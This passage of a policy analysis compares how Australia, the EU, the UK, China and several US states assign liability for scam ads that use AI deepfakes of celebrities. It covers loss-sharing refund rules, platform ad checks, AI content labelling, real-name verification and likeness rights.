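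Companies must take "reasonable steps" on prevention, detection and disruption, and the phrase has its ordinary meaning. Whether a company has followed its sector's code is the main factor in judging if its steps were reasonable, but not the only one. A platform that follows the code therefore has a strong defence, though not the automatic one that Ofcom's codes would give it in the UK.

The government designated the three sectors on 22 May 2026, effective the next day, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). The designation covers social media, instant messaging and search engine advertising. The Treasury then consulted on draft rules and codes until 25 June, according to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework*.

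The Australian Government's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (2026) became final on 31 August and are in force. They mainly settle which companies the framework covers. Platforms must meet both a user test and a revenue test, which the consultation had set at 200,000 average monthly users in Australia and worldwide group revenue of more than A$1 billion. Fraudsters could therefore move to smaller services that have no duties under the framework.

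The final rules contain nothing on compensation. They also omit the draft's section on the "statement of compliance", a document that a company would have to give anyone who complained about a scam. The Australian Treasury (2026) explains in its notes on the draft that this duty takes effect only when the government makes rules about it. Without the statement, Peter would find it harder to learn whether the platform had done what the law required.

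The codes, which contain the detailed duties, were still drafts in early December 2026. They are due to start on 31 March 2027, or the day after registration if that is later.

### What the draft code would require of platforms

The Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—SPF Codes) Instrument 2026* (2026) goes further than Ofcom's July draft. It would require platforms to take reasonable steps to verify the identity of every new user, not only advertisers. It would also require them to have systems that review each ad for signs of a scam before anyone sees it, a measure missing from Ofcom's draft.

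Before showing an ad, a platform would also have to verify that:

- it has not previously banned the advertiser;
- the person placing the ad has authority to act for the advertiser;
- the advertiser holds any Australian licence that it needs to sell the product;
- an advertiser claiming to be a registered charity is on the official register.

The fake video of the television presenter Anna Reid should fail the third check because the invented firm Harbour Wealth has no licence to sell investments. But the platform would first have to recognise the video as a financial ad, as it would under Ofcom's draft.

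The draft does not specify how strict these checks would be. The sentence on how platforms must verify a user's identity or an advertiser's licence breaks off after "the digital platform must". A code that accepted a typed-in company number would stop far fewer fraudsters than one that required an identity document and a call to the company.

A platform with reasonable grounds to suspect that an ad is a scam would have to stop showing it in Australia until it has finished investigating. The Act gives the platform 28 days to do so. If the ad is a scam, the platform would have to remove it, disable the accounts behind it and block content that is "the same or substantially similar". That last requirement is a stay-down duty, so Reid would not have to report each new version of the video.

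A platform that suspends an honest advertiser's ad by mistake would have to restore it as soon as practicable. The Act protects platforms from lawsuits over disruptions that they promptly reverse. The Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) asks whether small businesses need more safeguards, since a shop that depends on Facebook ads could lose a month's sales while a platform investigates.

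### Complaints, compensation and penalties

Peter would first complain to the platform, his bank or both, free of charge. Under the draft code, a company that had not resolved his complaint within 30 days would have to explain why and tell him how to take it to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free and independent ombudsman. AFCA will be the only outside complaints scheme for all three sectors, and companies had to join it by 1 September 2026, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from ASIC, the Australian financial markets regulator.

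The companies would also need systems for deciding together how much of the loss each should bear. The government can prescribe guidelines for this, but the rules of 31 August contain none. Without them, a bank could blame the platform for showing the ad, while the platform blamed the bank for allowing the payment.

The Treasury has proposed that companies automatically compensate people who lost less than A$3,000, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026). People with larger losses would have to go through the ordinary complaints process. The Treasury also asked whether companies should be able to deduct a victim contribution from the payment, like the excess on an insurance policy.

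Victims can also sue for damages, and regulators can seek civil penalties. The Act has two tiers of penalties, and breaches of the code fall into the lower one. In the higher tier, the maximum for a company can exceed A$50 million. A breach of the code can also breach one of the principles, but a company cannot be made to pay twice for the same conduct.

Twelve Australian consumer and community groups called the proposals "weak and confusing" in the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026). The basic problem is that the framework does not require companies to refund a victim merely because a scam took place. If every company took reasonable steps, the victim would bear the whole loss. If a company failed to do so, most of the evidence would be in its records.

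### The Australian regulator's case against Meta

The framework's duties will not apply to ads that ran before the duties start, so the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) relied on general consumer law when it sued Meta in the Federal Court in March 2022. The case is about Facebook ads that used the faces of well-known Australians to promote fake cryptocurrency schemes. The ACCC alleges that Meta itself misled users by publishing the ads, and that it also aided the scammers because it knew about such ads and did too little to stop them. In August 2024 the case was still before the court.

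The first allegation would make Meta responsible as a publisher, much as the Warsaw and Frankfurt courts have done. The second depends on what Meta knew. Meta has no immunity in Australia as broad as Section 230's. But the ACCC has to prove a breach of consumer law in a long lawsuit, whereas under the new framework it could rely on specific duties to check advertisers.

### When a European bank must refund a victim

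The Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. The Council, which represents the EU's governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), which draws on the Council's voting results. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives the date as 5 November. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after entering into force, so it would apply from October 2028 if it enters into force in January 2027.

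Until then, a 2015 EU directive gives victims a right to a refund for payments they did not authorise. On 15 October 2026 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened that right in a case about a Polish woman who typed her login details into a copy of her bank's website. A fraudster used them to take about €700. The court held that her bank had to refund her immediately, even if it thought she had been grossly negligent, but could try to recover the money from her later. The only exception is when the bank reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, according to the court's *Payment services* (2026).

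The new regulation would remove part of that protection. Under Article 56, a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence could delay the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates. It would then have to pay or explain its refusal.

Victims would gain a right to refunds for some payments they made themselves. Article 59 applies when a fraudster manipulates a consumer by "pretending to be the consumer's payment service provider", usually a bank, and uses channels attributed to that bank, such as its phone number, email address or website. The bank must refund the full amount if the customer promptly tells it and reports the fraud to the police, unless it can prove that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

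This right would not cover Peter, because the agent who phoned him claimed to represent an investment firm, not his bank. An ad would fall under Article 59 only if it impersonated the victim's own bank, for example by linking to a copy of the bank's website. The main refund right therefore excludes the typical impersonation ad, in which a famous person appears to recommend an investment.

Two other rules might help Peter. Under Article 65, a bank must suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If it fails to do so, it bears the whole loss unless the customer acted fraudulently. The bank has to prove that it complied, but an unusual payment is not by itself a reason to suspect fraud. A payment also counts as unauthorised under the text if someone else initiated it without the customer's consent. This could help Peter if a call-centre agent made the transfer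 through a remote-access program, but not if he made it himself.

### When a platform would repay a bank

According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, an announcement of the political agreement, a platform will be liable to a bank that has reimbursed a customer if someone informed the platform of "fraudulent content on their platform" and it failed to remove it. To make this recourse claim, the bank therefore has to show that it refunded the customer and that the platform knew about the content but left it up.

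This description comes from Parliament's summary. The claim does not appear in Articles 59, 59a or 59b, which cover bank impersonation refunds, notices and financial advertisers.

Article 59a helps to supply the notice by requiring banks to inform the hosting service without undue delay when a payment fraud starts with fraudulent content online. Banks must use the reporting system that the Digital Services Act already requires, and they can also apply to become trusted flaggers. If a bank reports an ad after one customer's loss, that report can therefore help support a claim when the same ad defrauds another customer.

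PwC Legal's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026) notes that hosting services and the largest platforms come under the EU's payments law for the first time. But, as under the hosting exemption, a platform owes nothing unless it has been notified, so the rule doesn't cover the first victims of an ad, who lose their money before anyone reports it.

The claim also depends on Peter's bank refunding him. If the bank does not have to and chooses not to, it has nothing to recover from the platform. The claim would be most useful against ads that pose as banks.

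### The licence check on financial advertisers

Article 59b would do more about ads like the one that deceived Peter. It would require the largest platforms and search engines to ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for an authorisation or registration number, or other proof that a licensed firm is behind the ad. If an advertiser doesn't provide this, the platform or search engine "shall refuse to allow the advertiser" to use its service for financial ads.

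The platform must also make "best efforts" to check the information before the ad runs, for instance against public registers of financial firms, but only if automated tools can do this proportionately. Advertisers alone are responsible for the accuracy of what they submit.

A fraudster could copy a real firm's number from a public register, and the number would match. Ofcom's draft specifies a passcode sent to the firm's own domain, but the EU text does not. The EU text also imposes no general duty to monitor ads, so a fraudster who presents the video as a news story might never face the register check.

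The duty to manage risks under the Digital Services Act would still apply. A platform could cite the check as one of its measures against scam ads, but the European Commission could require more.

### One loss of €5,000 in three places

Suppose Peter loses €5,000 to the fake video of Reid. Another victim's bank had reported the ad to the platform three days earlier, but the platform left it up. Peter made the transfer himself, to another person's account in his own country. The example applies the Australian and EU rules as if they were already in effect.

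| | Australia | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Act in force; main duties from 31 March 2027; codes in draft | Final vote due 14 December 2026; would apply 21 months after entry into force | Bank refunds in force since 7 October 2024 |
| Who repays Peter | The platform, the bank or both, if they broke their duties | The bank, if it ignored good reasons to suspect fraud; otherwise nobody | His bank, which recovers half from the bank that received the money |
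| What someone must prove | That a company failed in its duties and that this caused the loss | The bank must prove that it did not break its duty to suspend the payment | The bank must prove gross negligence or fraud if it wants to refuse |
| What the platform pays | A share of the loss, or all of it | Possibly the amount that the bank refunded | Nothing |

In Australia, the proposed automatic compensation would not apply because Peter's €5,000 loss is well above A$3,000. He would have a strong case against the platform, because it left the ad up after a report that gave it grounds for suspicion. If the platform had also failed to check the advertiser's licence, he could point to a second breach. The bank would owe him something only if it had failed too, for example by not warning him about a high-risk payment. If AFCA divided the loss 60 to 40, the platform would pay €3,000 and the bank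 €2,000.

In the EU, Peter's claim would depend on what his bank knew. If several customers had already reported the receiving account as fraudulent, the bank would struggle to justify not suspending the transfer, and it would owe him €5,000. It could then try to recover the money from the platform, which had received a report and done nothing. A court might hesitate to let the bank recover the whole amount after it had ignored warning signs. If the bank had no such warning, Peter would get nothing from it and would have to sue the platform under national law or the Digital Services Act.

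In the UK, Peter would need to prove much less. The rules cover up to £85,000 of losses from transfers within the country that a fraudster tricked a customer into making, well above his loss of roughly £4,300. His bank would normally have to refund him within five business days, though it could deduct up to £100. The sending and receiving banks would each bear about half, even if both had been careful. But the rules don't cover transfers abroad or to an account that Peter himself controls, so a victim who buys cryptocurrency through his own account before sending it to the fraudster may get nothing.

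Platforms in the UK pay nothing towards victims' losses, and the government's current plans rely on fines. On 1 December 2026 the minister Lucy Rigby backed Ofcom's draft codes, saying they would help prevent social media from becoming a "scammer's paradise", according to Anadolu's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*.

Peter is best off in the UK. But the cheapest-preventer argument counts against the UK rule, because the platform that showed the ad pays none of the refund. Under the Australian rule the platform may have to pay, but Peter has more to prove. A country could combine the two by having the bank refund the victim first and then letting the bank recover a share from the platform. The EU comes closest to this, but only for the few victims its banks have to refund.

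### Payments that platforms cannot see

The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, objects that platforms cannot see payments. Once Peter has left for the fake newspaper page, the platform does not know whether he paid, how much or to whom, so it cannot warn him about the transfer or stop it. If it shared the losses, the amount it owed would depend partly on how much money its users had and how well their banks checked payments. Banks that expected to recover refunds from platforms might also check less.

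Internet companies opposed an earlier version of the rules on similar grounds. In 2024 Parliament wanted Article 59 to make electronic communications companies, as well as banks, liable for impersonation fraud. EuroISPA's *EU Payments Services Regulation* (2024), a position paper from a group representing internet providers, called for deleting the article and strengthening cooperation instead. In the agreed text, Article 59 makes only the bank liable to the victim, though communications companies must take measures against impersonation.

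Supporters can answer that a platform does not need to see a payment to refuse an ad. It sees the video and the advertiser's account before the fraud begins, while the bank sees only a transfer at the end. If liability required seeing the whole fraud, banks would not be liable either. The risk that banks become careless is also limited, since under Article 65 a bank that ignores a suspicious payment bears the loss.

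Governments could also help banks and platforms share what they know. Article 59a allows banks and hosting services to exchange data about suspected fraudsters, and the largest platforms must set up a channel for doing so. But the exchange is voluntary, so a platform could open the channel and send little through it. Australia plans to require companies to report what they know to the ACCC, which could pass it to others. The rules for this are due by the end of 2027, up to nine months after the other duties start.

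A harder objection to answer is that nobody may be able to prove which ad led to a payment. Peter may remember Reid's face but not the advertiser's name. By the time he realises he has lost his money, the ad may be gone, and the EU's ad libraries leave out the content of ads that a platform has removed. Platforms could keep a record of who clicked on a removed scam ad, but they would have to store more personal data.

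Timing weakens the EU claim further. For example, an ad might take €5,000 from a different person each day. The first victim realises what happened on the fourth day, and the bank reports the ad that evening. If the platform removes the ad at once, it owes nothing for the €20,000 already lost. If it ignores the report and the ad runs for two more days, it could owe up to €10,000. The claim therefore gives the platform a reason to remove reported ads quickly, but little reason to check ads before they run. A fraudster can also upload a new version, which the bank may have to report separately.

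Australia's framework comes closer to the original argument because a platform can owe money for failing to check an ad that nobody has reported. Liability therefore depends on how good the platform's checks are, but the draft code sets no standard for them.

Loss-sharing does little for Reid because she lost no money. It helps her if the prospect of paying victims leads platforms to refuse ads that use her face, but only when those ads are scams. The Australian government plans to exclude misleading conduct by legitimate businesses from its definition of a scam, so a genuine vitamin company that used her face without permission would probably fall outside the framework.

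## The view that synthetic media should be labelled and its users identified

Loss-sharing rules determine who pays after a fraud, while China's rules apply earlier, to the software that makes the fake and the person who uses it. Supporters argue that if AI tools mark everything they generate and companies check every user's identity, viewers can recognise an AI impersonation and the police can find its maker.

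The AI tool used to make the fake video of Anna Reid would put a visible label on the picture and hide a code in the file. Peter would see the label before he clicked. The platform's software would read the code, and the toolmaker's records would link it to a registered user. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, likewise says in an announcement reprinted on zgm.cn that labels are meant to alert viewers and help officials trace content to its source. The EU also requires labels now, but does not require every user to register under a real name.

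### Consent and real names in China

China's rules on "deep synthesis", its legal term for generating or altering text, images, audio or video with AI, have been in force since 10 January 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis* (2022) require anyone who edits a person's biometric information, such as a face or voice, to get that person's separate consent. The toolmaker has to remind the user of this but does not have to check with the person, so a fraudster could ignore the reminder.

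Toolmakers must also verify their users' identities, for example by phone number or identity card number, before letting them publish anything. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners lists this real-name check among the core requirements. A third duty requires providers of services that could confuse the public, including voice imitation, to label the result "prominently in a reasonable place", according to a translation in CYRILLA, a database of internet law.

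### What platforms must do with marked and unmarked videos

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025) has required two kinds of label on synthetic content since 1 September 2025. Viewers can see or hear one. The other is hidden in the file's metadata (the data stored alongside the picture and sound) and identifies the company whose tool made the content.

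China's market regulator, 国家市场监督管理总局, published a mandatory technical standard, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), that took effect on the same day. The text of a video's visible label must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side, or 54 pixels on a typical phone video 1,080 pixels wide. The label must stay on screen for at least two seconds, and a viewer who looks away briefly could miss one shown for only that long.

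Platforms must therefore add a notice of their own. What it says depends on what they find:

| What the platform finds | Notice it must add |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the uploader declares that AI made the content | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |
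| None of these | None |

People who publish AI content must declare it, and nobody may remove, alter or forge the labels. A toolmaker may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the toolmaker must then keep a record of the user for at least six months. A fraudster who runs freely available software at home can make an unlabelled copy without asking a toolmaker, so no such record exists.

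None of these duties settles whether Reid agreed to appear. For that, Chinese law relies on her rights in her face and voice.

### The rights of the person copied

Beijing Daily's *遇AI“换脸”带货，消费者能否索赔？* (2026) sets out the main provisions. Article 1019 of the Civil Code forbids violating a person's likeness by forging it with information technology, and Article 1023 extends similar protection to the voice. Reid could therefore sue even the company that used her face to sell genuine vitamins.

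On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes (introduced in 最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Article 4 confirms that making and using a recognisable digital copy of a person without consent violates that person's rights, as does cloning a recognisable voice. Article 8 allows courts to issue an order before a case ends if waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair. Liu (2026) explains in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that such an order can bind platforms and AI companies as well as the person who posted the fake.

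The guidance also applies notice and takedown to AI companies. If a person complains that a tool is generating content that violates their rights and the company does not promptly stop it, the company is liable for the harm. Video platforms already had this duty under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which makes them share liability for any additional harm their delay causes.

China's E-Commerce Law goes further than the EU's hosting exemption by making a platform share liability if it knew *or should have known* that a seller was harming consumers and did not act. A buyer can then claim the whole loss from the platform. For goods that affect health, such as food supplements, the Advertising Law makes the publisher of a false ad share liability even if it was not at fault. Whether a platform counts as the publisher would depend on its role in the ad.

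### Who paid in the court cases

In a case the Supreme People's Court chose as a model for other courts, an education scholar surnamed Li sued a company that sold parenting books. In 2024 the company had hired an online promoter, who cut together clips of Li's lectures and added an AI-generated voice that closely resembled hers. A button beside each video led to the company's shop. According to China National Radio's *警惕！“仿冒名人带货”构成侵权 最高法给出判例* (2026), the company never checked where the clips came from or whether Li had agreed.

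On 18 July 2025 the Beijing Internet Court ordered the seller to apologise and pay the claimant 120,000 yuan (about $17,000), less than half of the 250,000 she had asked for. The judgment is final. The platform that showed the videos paid nothing. The seller had to pay even though someone else had made them, which gives businesses a reason to check their promoters.

The same court had ruled in April 2024, in China's first case on AI-generated voices, that a company had wrongly used a voice actor's voice to build a product. In March 2026 the Guangzhou Internet Court applied similar reasoning in the case of a live-selling host surnamed Yang. Yang had left a studio and forbidden further use of the host's face and voice, but the studio's account kept selling goods in real time with an AI copy of Yang. The court held the account's operator and Yang's former employer jointly responsible.

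Under the consumer protection law, buyers can also claim a refund from a seller who commits fraud, plus three times the price or 500 yuan, whichever is more. The September guidance confirms that courts can award this when a seller uses AI to fake a celebrity's endorsement.

### Rules on live selling and digital humans

Much of the AI impersonation that Chinese officials pursue takes place in live streams and short videos that sell goods, not in conventional paid ads. Since 1 February 2026, rules on live selling have forbidden hosts to use AI to impersonate someone else in commercial promotion and required platforms to take effective measures to prevent it. An AI-generated host must carry a continuous notice, not just a two-second label.

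The rule on marketing financial products online, which eight government bodies issued in April 2026, is more relevant to fake investment schemes. It took effect on 30 September and also covers third-party internet platforms, according to *汉坤专递* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Han Kun.

Rules on "digital humans", meaning virtual figures that imitate human appearance, are still in draft. The Cyberspace Administration published the draft on 3 April 2026, and the consultation closed on 6 May, according to Digital Policy Alert. Chen, a law professor, describes in an August commentary, *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026), how the draft would divide duties among those who supply the technology, those who offer the service, those who use it and the platforms that spread the result. Whoever actually controls the figure would bear final responsibility. The draft would also forbid building a figure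 from a person's face or voice without consent.

### What the enforcement figures count

The Cyberspace Administration regularly announces how much content platforms have removed on its orders. On 6 November 2026 it reported a campaign against AI impersonation of public figures. Xinhua's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026) reprints the announcement, which lists accounts on WeChat, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Kuaishou. Some had sold goods with cloned celebrity voices or with photos of celebrities' relatives. Others had falsely claimed that a star had dementia or posted in a star's name to win followers.

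Other totals come from TechNode (2026) and two AI-written summaries in the OECD's AI incident database, *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) and *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

| Reported | Target | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | AI impersonation of public figures in live selling | Over 8,700 | Over 11,000 | Digital Policy Alert |
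| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | TechNode |
| May 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | Not stated | Over 98,000 | OECD |
| September 2026 | Harmful AI content of all kinds | Over 5.6 million | 49,000 | OECD |
| 6 November 2026 | AI impersonation of public figures | Over 47,000 | 3,961 | Xinhua |

From the first campaign against impersonation to the second, the number of items rose more than fivefold and the number of accounts fell by almost two thirds. The second campaign also covered rumours and vulgar videos, so the change does not show whether fake endorsements became more common. Some totals may also overlap. KrASIA's *Douyin cracks down on AI imposters* reported a week before the November 2025 announcement that Douyin alone had penalised over 11,000 accounts since October.

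The February campaign shows one advantage of labelling rules. A missing label is itself a violation, so officials can act before anyone complains. To punish an account for fraud, by contrast, they need evidence that someone was deceived, and to protect Reid they usually need to know that she did not consent. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes the campaign as the first major enforcement action disclosed since labelling became mandatory.

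Individual sellers have faced fines and detention. Regulators in Quanzhou fined a company 150,000 yuan in a case involving AI copies of the supermarket founder Yu Donglai, according to the OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025). Police in Datong detained a man for selling goods with an AI copy of a Taiwanese party leader, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Use of AI-Generated Celebrity Likeness in Livestream Sales Leads to Detention* (2026). According to the November 2026 announcement, the regulator also dealt with platforms that had serious problems, but the announcement names none of them and mentions no fines.

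### A labelled fake that sold 16,000 sets

In October 2026 the actress Wu Yue discovered that an account called "Sister Hua's Skincare Diary" was using an AI copy of her face and voice to sell skincare products. The account had also copied the Olympic champions Deng Yaping and Guo Jingjing. The shop had recorded 16,492 sales of the product, 6,732 of them in the previous 30 days, worth an estimated 1.3 million yuan or more. The video carried a notice that it contained AI-generated content.

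CCTV's *AI换脸明星带货泛滥，维权难点到底在哪？* (2026) reports that Wu found the complaints process too slow and wrote an angry public post instead. The video soon disappeared, and the platform banned the account permanently. Someone with a smaller following might have waited much longer.

Thousands of people bought despite the notice, though nobody knows how many more would have bought without it. Some buyers may not have seen the video. According to CCTV, most AI videos in China now carry a label, but sellers have begun to use the label as a "shield" against accusations of deception. Beijing Daily explains that this fails in law because a label shows that the seller did not hide the technology, but cannot replace Wu's consent or make a false claim true. The Cyberspace Administration had already ordered platforms on 30 September 2026 not to relax their checks on a video because it carries an AI label.

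The law could still make the scheme unprofitable. The average sale was worth about 79 yuan, and three times that is less than 500 yuan, so the 500-yuan minimum would apply. If every sale went to a different buyer and each won a fraud claim, the seller would owe them about 8.2 million yuan on top of refunds, more than six times the estimated revenue. But few people will sue over a 79-yuan cream, and the seller may have no money left.

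CCTV's reporters also tested how easily anyone can make such a video. At one Beijing AI company, a technician made one in about five minutes from a photo of a face, a picture of the product and a short description. That company and the main Chinese video generators restrict requests for celebrities, but the reporters found merchants on shopping sites who offered to make a video of any star and left the legal risk to the customer.

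### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. Anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, unless the use is purely personal. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a notice that does not spoil the work is enough.

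Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the act gave providers of systems already on the market by that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply. Drafts asked toolmakers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because neither is reliable alone. The watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound that software can detect. The drafts also proposed a common icon for deepfakes.

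Unlike the Chinese measures, Article 50 does not require platforms to look for the marks. Even if a toolmaker marked the fake video of Reid correctly, Meta could show it to Peter without a notice and still comply with the article. The Digital Services Act fills part of this gap because its risk duties can lead the largest platforms to mark deepfakes. New York has a narrower rule on synthetic performers in ads.

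### Lost marks and missing labels

The hidden mark must still be detectable when the video reaches the viewer. A fraudster can easily remove metadata by filming the screen or saving the video in another format. An invisible watermark is harder to remove in these ways, but it is present only if the toolmaker added one. China therefore requires platforms to look for other traces of AI. CCTV notes that the platforms' software still misses some videos and that some uploaders still evade the labels.

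Labels may also be a poor guide to fraud, because honest makers of AI videos are more likely to use them than fraudsters are. Suppose 1,000 videos show celebrities recommending products. In 900 the celebrity really appears, 80 are AI videos that the celebrity has approved, and 20 are fraudulent fakes. If all the approved AI videos carry labels but only two of the fakes do, then 2 of the 82 labelled videos are fraudulent (2.4%), compared with 18 of the 918 unlabelled ones (2.0%). A viewer would learn almost nothing from the label about the risk of being defrauded.

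Experiments suggest that labels also have a weak effect on people who notice them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake video of a person confessing to wrongdoing. Warnings that it was fake reduced its influence on average but did not remove it, and participants who believed the warning often still judged the person guilty. If the same holds for ads, Peter could know that the video is artificial and still remember Reid recommending the scheme.

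An AI label also does not indicate fraud. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, found that the label made readers trust news headlines less, whether or not the headlines were true. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Honest advertisers who use AI would therefore lose some trust if their ads were labelled.

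The remaining worry is that people will trust whatever has no label. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this with false news headlines. Participants who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than did participants who saw no warnings. The effect was small, and the study did not test video ads. It would matter most in a country where nearly all honest AI content is labelled, because unlabelled fakes would then come mainly from people with a reason to hide.

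Defenders can reply that labels help platforms as well as Peter. A platform's software can check marks continuously without lapses in attention, and it can send every labelled video of a famous person recommending an investment to a human reviewer. This would catch careless fraudsters who use ordinary commercial tools, but not the 18 unlabelled fakes in the example.

### The price of real names

Identity checks are meant to catch the people whom labels miss. After the platform banned the account that had copied Wu, she and many others still asked publicly who had run it. The platform may well have known, because a real-name rule gives the company and the authorities a name, but not the victim. A real name also helps little if the fraudster rented or hijacked the account or works from abroad.

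Identity requirements burden everyone who registers. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of users who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular Korean services. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012, finding no evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly and noting that users had moved to foreign sites.

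The court also held that the rule discouraged lawful speech. Police can use identity records to find a whistleblower or a critic of the government as easily as a fraudster. This danger is inherent in China's system, because the Cyberspace Administration polices political speech as well as fake endorsements. The deep synthesis rules, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), list promoting "core socialist values" among their purposes, alongside protecting citizens' rights.

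Defenders answer that a user can register under a real name and still post under a pseudonym. The pseudonym protects the user from other users but not from the state or hackers. A better reply is to limit identity checks to people who buy ads. They have given the platform a payment method and want to reach strangers for money, so they have a weaker claim to anonymity than someone posting an opinion. Advertiser verification takes this narrower approach and would also apply to a fraudster whose video carries no mark.

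## The view that the person copied should control the copy

Supporters of a likeness right argue that a person's face and voice are that person's own, so using them in an ad without consent is a wrong in itself. With such a right, the television presenter Anna Reid could have the fake video removed and sue whoever used it, without proving that it cheated Peter or anyone else. China's Civil Code already lets people sue over a forged copy of their face or voice, and supporters want the same principle elsewhere. In the United States, most of this protection comes from state law, because Congress has passed a removal rule only for intimate images. A Danish likeness bill went to parliament in October 2026, and the UK has no general likeness right.

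### Why lack of consent should be enough

The argument is older than AI. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait had appeared without her permission on about 25,000 posters for a brand of flour. Although the flour was real and nobody had lost money, state lawmakers responded the next year with a statute, still in force, that forbids using a living person's name or picture in advertising without written consent.

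Consent is also easier to judge than fraud. A platform has to decide that the trading scheme is false to remove the fake video as a scam, but it only needs to know that Reid did not agree, which she can say herself, to remove it as an unauthorised copy. A consent test covers the company that uses her face to sell genuine vitamins, a case most anti-fraud rules leave out.

Reid may also act sooner than the victims. A friend could send her the ad on the day it appears, before most of them realise they have lost money.

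### State laws on ads and copies

| Law | What it forbids | What can follow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Using a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness in ads without consent; knowingly publishing an unauthorised voice or likeness; distributing tools made mainly to produce them | Court order, damages, the user's profits, criminal charge | In force since 1 July 2024 |
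| New York, Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice in advertising or trade without written consent | Court order, damages, criminal charge | In force since 1903, later extended to voices |
| New York, synthetic performer law | Using an AI-generated performer in an ad without disclosing it | Fine of $1,000, then $5,000 for each later breach | In force since 9 June 2026 |
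| California, Civil Code section 3344 | Knowingly using a person's name, voice, photograph or likeness in ads or on products without consent | At least $750, plus profits and legal costs | In force; faster court orders since 1 January 2026 |
| California, Penal Code section 528.5 | Credibly impersonating a real person online to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud | Up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, civil claim | In force since 2011 |
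| Illinois, Right of Publicity Act | Distributing an unauthorised digital replica, or knowingly helping someone to do so | Damages | AI amendments in force since 1 January 2025 |
| Pennsylvania, Act 35 of 2025 | Making or distributing a digital forgery with intent to defraud or injure | Up to seven years in prison if the aim is fraud | In force since September 2025 |

Tennessee's law has the broadest scope. It covers a platform that makes a copied voice or likeness available while knowing that the person did not authorise it, so a clear report from Reid could give the platform that knowledge. It also covers toolmakers, but only if the tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce unauthorised copies. That might include a website that sells clones of named singers, but probably not a general video generator, even if fraudsters often use it.

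New York's synthetic performer law does not cover impersonation ads, because it defines a synthetic performer as one whom viewers would not recognise as any identifiable real performer. An advertiser therefore has to disclose an invented AI model but has no duty under this law to disclose a fake Reid. The older Civil Rights Law covers Reid instead.

The older statutes did not anticipate voice cloning. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), Bette Midler sued over a car commercial in which another singer imitated her. The Ninth Circuit held that section 3344 covers only a person's actual voice, but it let her sue under California's judge-made law because the advertiser had deliberately imitated a distinctive and widely known voice. A voice clone is also an imitation, though software derives it from recordings of the real person, so a little-known Californian might have a weaker claim than Midler did.

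New York's old Civil Rights Law has been easier to apply to AI copies. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, accusing the company of selling AI clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan let their claims under that law proceed, which suggests that it can cover a toolmaker that sells the copy itself.

Under a 2026 change to California procedure, anyone a court orders to stop using a person's likeness generally has two business days to comply after receiving the order. Reid would still need a lawyer and a judge to get that order. Other states have focused on the forger. Washington made it a crime in 2025 to distribute a forged digital likeness with intent to defraud, but this helps little if the fraudster is abroad and unidentified.

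### Why courts disagree about suing the platform

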